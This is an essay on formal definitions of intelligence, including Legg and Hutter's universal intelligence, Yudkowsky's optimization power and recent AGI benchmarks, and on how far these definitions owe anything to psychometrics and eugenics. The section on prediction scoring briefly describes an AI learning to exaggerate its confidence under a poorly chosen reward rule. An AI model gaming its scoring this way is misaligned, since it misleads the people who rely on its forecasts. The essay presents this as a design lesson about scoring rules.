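Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, offer a numerical measure of intelligence. They survey definitions, mostly by psychologists, condense them into the phrase "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then express each part of the phrase mathematically.

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward stands in for a goal, because you can reward a dog or a simple program for doing the right thing even though you can't tell it in words what you want. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins turn out to be biased, a good agent will notice after a while and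 change its guess.

The formula for universal intelligence is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent, which Legg and Hutter treat as a rule giving the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. It could be a program or "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard".
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule giving the probability of each observation and reward.
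- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment over the whole future. Legg and Hutter admit only environments that pay out no more than 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but simple, because a very short program can print it. A random string of the same length has no such shortcut.
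- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight the environment gets. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Σ means that one adds up the results for every environment that a computer program could describe and that respects the limit on rewards.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's score.

An example with invented numbers shows how the weights work. Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 10 bits, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/1,024. An agent with an expected reward of 0.8 in the simple environment and zero in the complex one scores 0.1. An agent that earns the maximum reward of 1 in the complex environment and zero in the simple one scores about 0.001, about a hundredth as much.

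This is why Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on the formula. Chess is a single, fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue could only play chess. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations and usually repeats the best one.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give the simpler ones more weight because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would count as wrong on an intelligence test.

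The score also discounts luck. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn, and gives the note to anyone who says yes. After a dozen rounds a sensible player has learned to say yes every time, but the man has secretly decided to shoot anyone who says yes in the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might say no and live. The player who says yes still scores higher, because the definition measures expected success across many environments, not the result in one.

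Unlike an IQ, this score doesn't depend on how others perform. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure because some machines could outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and because the population of machines keeps changing. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, since no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated it by generating random programs, treating each as an environment and averaging the rewards an agent earned in them. They found that the estimate depends on the programming language, because the language determines which environments count as simple.

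The agent's own goals don't appear in the formula. In an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) explain that reward is, strictly speaking, a separate "goal system's" interpretation of the state of the world, and that they fold this system into the environment for convenience. An agent gets its score by pursuing whatever each environment rewards. A brilliant machine that ignored the rewards and calculated digits of pi would therefore score badly, although it is the sort of machine that the AI risk argument is about. The formula is a good measure of how well an agent adapts to goals that others set, but it fits the risk argument less neatly than its fame suggests.

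### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's measure judges an agent by its own preferences. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, a 2008 blog post, he rejects scoring the agent by the average utility of the outcomes it achieves, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't fix the zero point or scale of an agent's utilities. Adding 3 to all of them, or multiplying them all by 5, changes the agent's average but not its preferences, so the averages of two agents with different goals can't be compared.

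He counts outcomes instead. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from two things: the agent's ranking of the possible outcomes, and some way of measuring how many outcomes there are. One then works out what share of them the agent ranks at least as high as the outcome it actually got. The smaller the share, the smaller the target it hit. Expressed in bits:

optimization power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one reached)

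Suppose a door has a panel of ten on/off switches, and only one of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings opens it. If an agent wants the door open and finds that setting, it has exerted 10 bits of optimization power, because only 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes is at least as good as the one it reached. If two settings opened the door, the agent would have exerted 9 bits by finding either one. Twenty bits corresponds to a target of about one in a million.

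Suppose a second agent wants the door shut. If it leaves the door shut, it has exerted only about 0.001 bits of optimization power, because 1,023 of the 1,024 settings keep it shut. If the door opens, it scores 0. The open door therefore gets the highest score by the first agent's preferences and the lowest by the second's, and the measure doesn't rank one agent's preferences above the other's.

Besides the preferences, the measure leaves open how likely each outcome was to begin with. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later review of such proposals, makes this explicit by assuming a "default distribution", which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing in particular. If the cleaner always leaves the switches in the position that opens the door, an agent that aims for an open door has done little to achieve it.

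You can give anything a high score by assuming it wanted whatever happened. If you toss a coin thirty times, the sequence you get had about one chance in a billion. If some mind wanted exactly that sequence, it exerted 30 bits of optimization. Yudkowsky answers that you should attribute preferences to something only when this helps predict what it will do. You can predict that Deep Blue will beat you without knowing what moves it will make, so it helps to think of it as trying to win. If a coin always lands heads, assuming that it wants to doesn't improve your predictions.

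Yudkowsky defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so optimization power alone isn't enough. An intelligent agent must hit small targets in many kinds of problem, and must do so with few resources. According to a summary of his post *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, one should divide the optimization power by the resources used, or by the amount of optimization that went into building the agent. In *Optimization*, another post from 2008, he calls evolution stupid by human standards because it used so much more time and material than human engineers do, even though they still can't make a butterfly.

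Dividing by resources is the weakest part of the definition. The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply doing this made little sense, and Yudkowsky conceded that it was "handwaving". He thought he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which only some pairs of minds can be ranked by intelligence.

A reader raised another objection by comparing two tasks that each require ten million binary digits. In the first, the digits must all be the same. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form an audio file of a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so the score is lower, although almost everyone would say that writing a song takes more intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because we immediately see how to write a short program for it. Someone who could only submit random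 strings and hear whether they passed would find it harder than the song. This supports using bits to measure how small the target is, but it also shows that bits don't measure what people usually mean by difficulty.

### Prediction and steering

The latest full statement of this approach is in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the research institute that Yudkowsky founded. They define intelligence as "the work of predicting the world, and the work of steering the world", as quoted in Reason's hostile review, *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. Their online supplement *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering* compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but they are all engines because each turns some other form of energy into motion.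 In the same way, anything that does the work of predicting and steering is intelligent, whatever it is made of.

They argue that predictions can be scored objectively, because one can check a forecast against what happens. But the scoring rule must be chosen carefully. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the sky is blue and a 20 per cent chance that it is grey. If its trainers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave the true outcome, an honest forecast earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. (The supplement gives 0.64, which leaves out the second term.) A forecast of 100 per cent blue earns 0.8 on average, so the AI would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

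Using the logarithm of the probability solves the problem. With natural logarithms, an honest forecast of 80 per cent scores about −0.50 on average, a forecast of 90 per cent scores about −0.54, and a forecast of 100 per cent risks a score of minus infinity. The logarithm also improves on other rules that reward honesty, because it gives the same total whether you ask about the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground in one question or two.

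Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that there is roughly one good way to evaluate predictions, and that good predictors with the same information will tend to agree. This holds for any given set of questions, but somebody still has to choose the questions, and an excellent weather forecaster may be hopeless at predicting elections.

Steering is different because it has a free parameter, the destination. Two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled and want opposite things. In the supplement's example, Alice likes pepperoni on her pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. If each ends up with a pineapple pizza, Bob has steered well and Alice has steered badly. You can't tell how competent either of them is without knowing what they wanted.

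In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that some steering strategies may still be objectively good, and point out that you can teach people to drive without knowing where they want to go. But in their account, the destination has no objectively correct value.

They support the split between prediction and steering with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. In their rough version, anything that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or well described by a set of probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. Their example of inefficiency is Aesop's fox, who can't reach the grapes and decides they must be sour. If he later refuses to buy the same grapes cheaply, his failure to reach them has distorted his prediction of how they taste. Strictly, the 1940s theorem takes probabilities as given and yields only the utility function, so the part about beliefs needs related results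 by others. This doesn't weaken the distinction, because any theory that separates beliefs from desires would support it.

The supplement ends by saying that readers are welcome to define intelligence differently in other contexts, because "Words are just words". In the book, though, "artificial intelligence" should suggest "artificial prediction and steering", not book smarts, consciousness or resemblance to a human.

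### The defence at its strongest

Set side by side, the definitions and the theorem behind them look like this:

| Account | What goes in | What comes out | What is left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (not a definition of intelligence) | Consistent preferences between lotteries | A utility for each outcome | The preferences, and the zero and unit of the scale |
| Rational agent | Perceptions, prior knowledge, possible actions, a performance measure | The action with the best expected score | The performance measure |
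| Means-ends skill | A final goal and a situation | A judgement of skill, with no number | The final goal |
| Universal intelligence | The agent's behaviour in all computable environments with limited rewards | A score between 0 and 1 | The language that decides which environments are simple |
| Optimization power | A ranking of outcomes, a measure of how many there are, the outcome reached | A number of bits | The ranking, and the default distribution |
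| Prediction and steering | Forecasts and what happened; a destination and where the agent ended up | A score for forecasts, but no single score for steering | The destination |

The supplement doesn't discuss eugenics, so this defence is a reconstruction from it and the other definitions. None of these definitions mentions persons, heredity, groups or worth. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for race or parentage, and Yudkowsky's count of outcomes doesn't depend on whether the agent was born or built. Universal intelligence and optimization power, unlike IQ, are defined without reference to human beings.

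The definitions also apply to things that nobody would place in a hierarchy of persons. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the stock market as predicting short-term share prices and the chess program Stockfish as steering on a chessboard. Both do so better than any individual human. Stockfish's skill at chess doesn't imply that it deserves a vote or should have more descendants than a weaker program.

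Yudkowsky, one of the defenders, considered IQ as a measure in 2008 and rejected it as parochial. He asked readers to imagine the Wright brothers designing an aeroplane with a "Fly-Q" test, standardised on the average pigeon and full of questions about wingspan. The test might rank pigeons quite well, but it wouldn't help anyone build a flying machine.

Defenders can also drop the word "intelligence" altogether. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky wrote that the idea of a "powerful optimization process" is both necessary and sufficient for discussing an AI that could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He argued that if a machine wipes out humanity, "you are still dead", even if someone insists that it is mechanical and so "not really intelligent". The three-step risk argument is already worded in terms of capability, so it doesn't depend on the word, and a critic can't refute it by pointing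 to the history of IQ tests.

Defining intelligence as goal achievement is a strong answer to the slogan "race science all the way down", provided the definitions have a source other than race science. It does not answer the argument about ranking, because Legg and Hutter's formula explicitly covers people as well as machines.

### Does the definition cover too much?

The breadth of these definitions helps the defence but also weakens it. If a stock market is intelligent, the word may have lost so much of its meaning that arguments using it prove little about what most people mean by it. No critic seems to have put the objection in quite those words, but Reason's review comes close. It argues that markets fully meet Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because they predict scarcity through prices and steer resources to where people value them most. Nobody designed markets or fully understands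 them, and they have produced prosperity rather than catastrophe.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't appear to have answered the review directly, but their supplements contain a reply. They made the definition broad deliberately, and compare it to a definition of "engine" that covers both rockets and hamster wheels. Such a definition still excludes rocks, and it doesn't imply that a hamster wheel can do what a rocket does. Things that meet the definition still differ in the ways that matter, which are how much of the work they do and over how wide a domain. Yudkowsky's test for attributing preferences narrows the definition further, because it excludes anything whose behaviour we can predict just as well without them, such as the coin that always lands heads.

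Another supplement, *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, says that a market can be smarter than an individual investor at pricing shares, even though it can't plan a dinner or play chess. Someone who buys Nintendo shares because he loves Super Mario is unlikely to profit, since the sellers have heard of Super Mario too and the price already reflects it. The supplement calls the market "efficient" relative to him, meaning that its prices may be wrong but he can't predict how.

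The reply works as a defence of the definition. A technical term can reasonably cover unfamiliar cases, as long as people keep using it in the technical sense. Reason's example is fair in showing that being good at prediction and steering isn't enough to make something dangerous. The risk argument is consistent with this, because the danger depends on its second step, that a capable machine may pursue ends its makers did not intend. No definition can establish that step.

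Reason also objects that the definition assumes its conclusion. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without clearing it. If intelligence includes steering by definition, then any intelligent machine must try to shape the world. Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated this objection, arguing that very good prediction requires some steering, because predicting the physical world requires designing experiments, and finishing an experiment may require noticing halfway through that you need stronger magnets. Reason replies that this shows only that systems that can't act will predict some things less well.

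Reason is right that one can't learn what a machine will do by defining a word. If someone built a system that only predicted, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say that it had half of what they call intelligence, and they could not infer that it had a goal. But the review's account of current AI is badly out of date. It says that language models can't act in the world and that engineers write the planning parts of AI agents by hand. Companies now train the models themselves to plan and carry out long tasks, so there is little doubt that machines will steer as well as predict.

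Another worry is that achieving goals depends on much besides intelligence. When Yudkowsky published his measure in 2008, a commenter asked what distinguished it from wealth and power, which also help people bring about unlikely outcomes. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Donald Trump as an example. It argues that he is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government as legitimate and the government gives him authority, not because his brain is the best optimizer on Earth.

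Dividing by resources was supposed to deal with this. That might work for computing time or money, which can be counted, but it is much less clear how to count an official position, a reputation or many friends. The problem hardly arises for chess programs, because both sides start with the same pieces, but it would be severe among people. If two women had the same abilities, but one was rich and well connected and the other was neither, they would reach very different outcomes, and a measure that failed to correct for this would rate the first as more intelligent.

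## Where the definitions came from

The defence from decision theory includes the factual claim that people who define intelligence by goals did not get the idea from psychometrics. We can check much of this from their citations, although authors may not cite everything they borrowed. The claim is true of most goal-based definitions, but only half true of Legg and Hutter's, the best known of them, and false of several recent definitions of AGI.

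### From bets to textbooks

In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote *Truth and Probability*, an essay on how to work out people's beliefs and desires from their choices. He gives the example of a traveller at a crossroads who thinks he knows the way but could cross a field to ask someone. The distance he is willing to walk shows how confident he is. Suppose reaching the right place is worth 10 units more to him than reaching the wrong one, and he would accept a detour that left him 2 units worse off, but no more. Then he is 80 per cent sure of his road, because a 20 per cent chance of losing 10 units is an expected loss of 2.

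Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem followed in the 1940s and took the probabilities as given. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences between acts. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on a result like Savage's.

None of this work measured ability. The traveller's choice shows how sure he is and how much he cares, but not how clever he is. AI researchers later used the theory as a standard for what a machine ought to do, and Russell and Norvig built their 1995 textbook around it. *Unsocial Intelligence* uses the term "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. It places the view in AI's tradition of maximising expected utility and compares it to the remark that reason is the slave of the passions, which David Hume made more than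 a century before Galton coined the word "eugenics".

Bostrom's account of means-ends reasoning belongs to the same tradition, and his example of the man who ignores pain on Tuesdays comes from moral philosophy. Bostrom denies in his 2014 book that a machine would need "general" intelligence to match or surpass us, according to *Unsocial Intelligence*. Yudkowsky's optimization power combines a preference ordering with the bit, the unit used in information theory, a field founded by the engineer Claude Shannon in 1948. Yudkowsky did discuss IQ, but as an example of how not to measure machines.

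The defenders are therefore right about where the content of these definitions came from. But decision theorists didn't call what they were studying "intelligence", and Russell and Norvig mostly wrote "rational", so someone had to decide that success at achieving goals should be called "intelligence".

### Seventy definitions

AI researchers had been using the name this way for decades. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, described intelligent action as behaviour "appropriate to the ends of the system" and adapted to its environment. Legg and Hutter quote this description in their 2007 survey, *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, which lists 18 definitions from dictionaries and organisations, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers.

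The psychologists include several people from the history of eugenics and mental testing, among them Binet, Terman and Yerkes. Herrnstein and Murray's entry, from *The Bell Curve*, is "cognitive ability". The names alone prove little, because a survey has to include definitions its compilers don't share. How often each group mentions goals is better evidence. Excluding Legg and Hutter's own entry, 9 of the 17 AI researchers mention goals or ends, compared with only about 5 of the 35 psychologists. Most of the other psychologists describe learning, reasoning or adapting to new situations.

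Legg and Hutter's phrase, "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", closely resembles earlier wording from both AI research and psychology. The AI researcher David Fogel wrote in 1995 of behaviour that meets "goals in a range of environments". The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton spoke in 2003 of abilities that lead to "successful adaptation to a wide range of environments".

In *Universal Intelligence*, the paper that presents their formula, Legg and Hutter draw the phrase from psychology alone. They quote ten definitions, nine by individual psychologists and one by the American Psychological Association, starting with Binet's. They find that all ten describe an individual dealing with an environment. Many imply that the individual can succeed or "profit", and success implies a goal. The emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the individual can't know in advance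 what the environment will be like.

The goal mostly has to be inferred, but Robert Sternberg's definition includes it explicitly. He describes intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life, within your own social and cultural setting. One person may want good grades, and another to be a basketball player or an actress. Sternberg was a psychologist who thought conventional tests were too narrow, so a definition from psychology need not be based on IQ.

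However, Legg and Hutter were friendlier to IQ testing than one would expect from the defence. They acknowledged that arguments about intelligence are partly about "how we measure and value humans", and that questions about race had led many people to avoid the subject, but added that things were not as bad as people sometimes claimed. They wrote that standard tests all measure roughly the same thing, give stable results and predict academic performance, citing the psychologist Linda Gottfredson among others.

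Legg and Hutter also quoted a definition from a statement that Gottfredson wrote and 52 experts signed. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning quickly. Legg and Hutter called this a fairly mainstream view and saw no conflict with their own. They argued that these abilities help people achieve goals, but that a machine might succeed with quite different ones. They preferred to define intelligence by its effects.

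Terman's definition, "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", fared worse. They said it only moved the problem to defining abstract thinking.

### What psychology contributed to the formula

The paper starts with psychologists' definitions and ends with a formula, but Legg and Hutter say they originally derived the formula from Hutter's earlier work on AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every environment that a program could describe and that fits its observations so far, treats simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. Hutter had defined a ranking of agents by intelligence, with AIXI at the top, and the formula turns that ranking into a score.

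Hutter published the ordering in a 2005 book, and a short description of the new measure also appeared in 2005. The survey of definitions came out in 2007. Legg and Hutter had been collecting definitions for years by then, so the dates don't settle which idea occurred to them first. But each part of the formula has a source that can be identified:

- The agent, the environment and the reward come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Control engineers use the same set-up under other names. Legg and Hutter also mention tests on animals, which use rewards too.
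- Expected total reward is a version of expected utility. Researchers usually give later rewards less weight, but someone then has to choose how much less. Legg and Hutter avoided the choice by limiting the total reward that an environment can pay.
- The weights come from algorithmic information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures complexity by the length of computer programs. Legg and Hutter support them by pointing out that IQ tests reward people for finding the simplest pattern. In Raven's progressive matrices, for example, one has to pick the shape that best continues a series.
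- The set of environments comes from the theory of computation. The demand that it be wide matches what psychologists say about adaptability, and Legg and Hutter cite Arthur Jensen's description of intelligence as "a general factor" in support of generality.

Legg and Hutter took reasons for parts of the formula from psychology, but none of its mathematics. The formula contains no g and no comparison with a population. It would be the same without the survey, but Legg and Hutter would have lost their main argument for calling the result "intelligence". They wrote that the core of their case was to take a mainstream informal definition and formalise it step by step. To validate the formula, they checked it against the qualities that psychologists want in a test, such as validity and freedom from bias.

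Legg and Hutter also disagreed with the testers about complexity. Gottfredson had written that g is the ability to deal with complexity. Legg and Hutter replied that a complex environment can be easy, and imagined one that is full of intricate patterns but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

The other disagreement is more about how people are tested. Most standard tests are static, and measure what someone knows and how well they solve one-off problems. Someone who learns well but has had little schooling may therefore get a low score, and Legg and Hutter thought it would be a mistake to call that person unintelligent if intelligence is the capacity to learn. They preferred "dynamic" tests, in which the tester gives feedback after each problem and watches the person adapt. Terman, by contrast, had inferred feeble-mindedness from schooling itself, because few women in the Chicago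 study had got beyond the fifth grade.

Universal intelligence therefore owes something to research on human intelligence, but it is not IQ expressed as a formula. A critic who equates it with IQ is more wrong about what the formula measures than a defender who denies any influence from that research, but the defender is more wrong about why anyone should accept the formula as a measure of *intelligence*.

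### What "general" meant

Bender and Hanna criticize the phrase "general intelligence" in particular, which AI researchers share with Spearman. The term "artificial general intelligence" seems to have a different origin. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud about future military technology. Gubrud described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could be used wherever an operation would otherwise need a human mind.

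Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, suggested the same term in about 2001 as a title for a book that Goertzel was editing. According to *Unsocial Intelligence*, people often trace its popularity to the contrast with "narrow AI", software that does one kind of task. A general system, in this sense, can apply what it has learned from one kind of problem to another. Spearman's general factor, by contrast, is a statistical pattern in the test scores of many people. A single machine could be general in the AI researchers' sense even if no such pattern existed.

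The two senses are easy to confuse, though, and some researchers have deliberately combined them. *Unsocial Intelligence* describes work by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2021), who applied factor analysis, the statistical method behind g, to results from experiments on machines. A long-standing limitation of the method also applies here, which is that it can show that one hidden cause would explain a set of correlations but can't rule out other causes that would explain them equally well.

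### Gottfredson's statement and "Sparks of AGI"

The clearest case of borrowing from psychometrics is the statement Legg and Hutter quoted, which appeared in the Wall Street Journal in 1994, during the dispute over *The Bell Curve*. Bender and Hanna describe it as a defence of the book, which argued that racial groups differ in intelligence and that the differences are mostly genetic. The signatories held that genes contribute more than environment to differences in IQ between individuals, and that a person's IQ changes little after childhood. They also described average differences between racial groups, but wrote that there was no definitive explanation for them.

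In spring 2023, a Microsoft Research team led by Sébastien Bubeck released *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper about OpenAI's model GPT-4. The team reported that GPT-4 could solve new and difficult problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields, and saw this as the first "sparks" of AGI. They cited the 1994 statement for a definition of intelligence.

People outside the company soon noticed that the paper used Gottfredson's definition. On 12 April the web developer Baldur Bjarnason pointed this out in *Linda Gottfredson* (2023) and linked to a page about her from the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group that monitors extremists. Bender and Hanna say they told Bubeck about the letter's contents and context, and that he and his co-authors quickly removed both the citation and the definition.

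The sentence the team had quoted doesn't mention race, heredity or IQ, and one could accept it while rejecting the rest of the statement. The objection was to treating the statement as a neutral scientific authority, when its purpose was to support one side in a dispute about race and heredity. That is a good reason to cite something else, but not a reason to think that GPT-4's results depended on a theory of race.

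Bender and Hanna go further and write that the team "had no other source to cite" for a definition of intelligence. This is wrong, because Legg and Hutter's collection of some 70 definitions had been available since 2007. The episode still counts against the defence, because a prominent team took its definition of general intelligence from a psychologist even though goal-based definitions had been in AI textbooks for years.

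It is harder to say how typical the team was. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that AI researchers have debated general intelligence "largely without reference" to the literature on testing people, and describes this as surprising because that literature contains a definition. If so, most of these researchers were neither copying psychometrics nor making much effort to avoid it.

### Machines ranked against people

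Other definitions take a scoring method from the study of human beings. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in the Google DeepMind paper *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, review nine earlier proposals by computer scientists, philosophers and companies. None of the nine is a psychometric theory. Morris and colleagues then sort systems by how many kinds of task they can do and how well they do them compared with people.

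A system is "Competent" at a task if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult, "Expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" if it reaches the 99th, and "Superhuman" if it outperforms everyone. A Competent AGI must reach the median on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals one level lower, at "Emerging", because they were competent at some tasks, such as writing short essays, but not at most.

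The comparison group changes with the task. For writing in English, it includes only adults who are literate and fluent in the language. This differs from an IQ test, which places everyone of the same age on one scale, but a percentile is still a rank among people.

"Levels of AGI," a 2023 paper that Legg co-wrote, ranks machines by percentiles of human adults. This avoids one of the difficulties that had led him and Hutter to reject relative scores in 2007, which was that the population of machines constantly changes. But two machines that both outperform every human still get the same rank, even if one is many times better than the other.

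Burnell and colleagues, again with Legg as a co-author, came closer to psychology in 2026. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition, which they draw from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. A system and a large sample of people would take the same range of unpublished tests for each faculty, under the same conditions. The system's score would be the percentage of people it outperformed. Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with invented systems and give no results for real ones.

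They propose that the sample should represent the adult population but include only people who have finished secondary school, because many real tasks need knowledge that people usually get through formal education. That is sensible for finding out what work a machine can do, but it also means that the standard for "human" performance excludes many human beings, which universal intelligence never does.

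Legg's work moved from a formula that doesn't refer to people to a test that depends on a human sample. Others still use the formula. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress in AI as a rise in an agent's hypothetical Legg–Hutter score over all computable tasks or another very broad set of tasks.

### An IQ-style test for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most openly psychometric definition. It sets the bar for AGI at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, and measures this using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. That theory grew out of a century of factor analysis of mental tests and shaped most of the major tests psychologists now give to individuals. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as memory and visual processing, and each of these into narrower ones. In many versions, g is at the top.

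Raymond Cattell, the first of the three psychologists the theory is named after (not James McKeen Cattell, who measured the senses), campaigned for eugenics. In *The Fight for Our National Intelligence* (1937), he warned that Britain's average intelligence was falling because less intelligent people were having more children. John Horn and John Carroll developed the theory from later data, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on Cattell's politics.

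Hendrycks and colleagues adapt tests for people to ten abilities and give each a maximum of 10 per cent. Some questions are very simple. One asks whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, and another asks for 9 × 10 × 11. A total of 100 per cent counts as AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
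| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

In August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed only these two models, so the scores are of little use for judging current systems. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them named a definition or a test.

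Hendrycks and colleagues gave the ten results equal weight in their total to reward breadth, so the total isn't a g score, which psychometricians calculate from the correlations between tests. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly distinguishes the theory, which nobody designed for judging AI, from AI researchers' choices about how to adapt and weight the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights would be reasonable and that their examples are in English and not culturally neutral. They also warn that the total can mislead, since a system could score 90 per cent and be unable to form a lasting memory. They recommend reporting all ten results.

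Like Yudkowsky and Soares, they compare intelligence to an engine, but they conclude that each part has to be tested separately, because an engine is only as good as its weakest parts.

Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which warns that AI could cause human extinction. His co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who have given similar warnings, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. This is awkward for the defence, because although some people who worry about AI risk take their notion of intelligence from decision theory, some of the most prominent have endorsed a definition built on mental tests.

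But Hendrycks and colleagues' argument about risk doesn't depend on that definition. They list other kinds of AI that could matter strategically and could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can create a pandemic virus and AI that can attack a country's power grid or banks. Each is defined by what it can do, and none has to pass the ten tests. A defender would only have to drop the claim that everyone who makes the argument shares one definition of intelligence.

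The table sorts the definitions by the sources their authors acknowledged. "Mixed" definitions combine human psychology or human norms with ideas from other sources.

| Definition | From decision theory, philosophy or computer science | From the study of human abilities | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig's rational agent | Choosing the action with the best expected score | No evident borrowing | Decision-theoretic |
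| Bostrom's means-ends skill | Reasoning about means to any end | No evident borrowing | Decision-theoretic |
| Yudkowsky's optimization power | A preference ordering, measured in bits | None; he rejected IQ as a model | Decision-theoretic |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction and steering | Separate treatment of beliefs and goals | No evident borrowing | Decision-theoretic |
| Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence | The whole formula | The informal definition, and the case for calling the result intelligence | Mixed |
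| Morris and colleagues' levels | Earlier definitions of AGI | Percentiles of skilled adults | Mixed |
| Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties | Testing what a system can do, however it does it | The list of faculties, and a human sample for comparison | Mixed, mostly psychological |
| *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, first version | No evident borrowing | Gottfredson's definition | Psychometric |
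| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score | Equal weights, chosen for breadth | The theory of abilities and the tests | Psychometric |

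## What a concept's origin can prove

Most of the goal-based definitions have a documented source outside psychometrics, but some definitions of AGI do not. Defenders who cite the first fact as proof that AGI is not a eugenic idea, or critics who cite the second as proof that it is, would be assuming that we can judge a concept by its origin. Philosophers have argued about that assumption for almost a century, and many now hold that origins matter only in particular circumstances.

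### The genetic fallacy

The Greek philosopher Xenophanes remarked that if horses and cattle could draw, they would draw their gods as horses and cattle. He was suggesting that the Greeks believed in human-looking gods only because they were human themselves. Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, observes that the gods could still look human, whatever made the Greeks think so, even though the remark feels like a refutation. Inferring that a belief is false from how people came to hold it is called the genetic fallacy.

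Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel coined the term "genetic fallacy" in 1934. One of the mistakes they meant was substituting the history of a science or an institution for an analysis of its structure. To find out what Legg and Hutter's formula measures, for example, we have to read the formula rather than the history of IQ testing.

At about the same time, Hans Reichenbach separated the "context of discovery", how someone arrived at a theory, from the "context of justification", whether there is good reason to accept it. He made the distinction in a book he wrote in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin. Srinivasan suggests that it was partly a defence against the Nazis, who were condemning theories of "Jewish origin", including his own. The critics of AGI object to what eugenicists wanted, not to anyone's ancestry, but the rule against judging ideas by their origins applies to them too.

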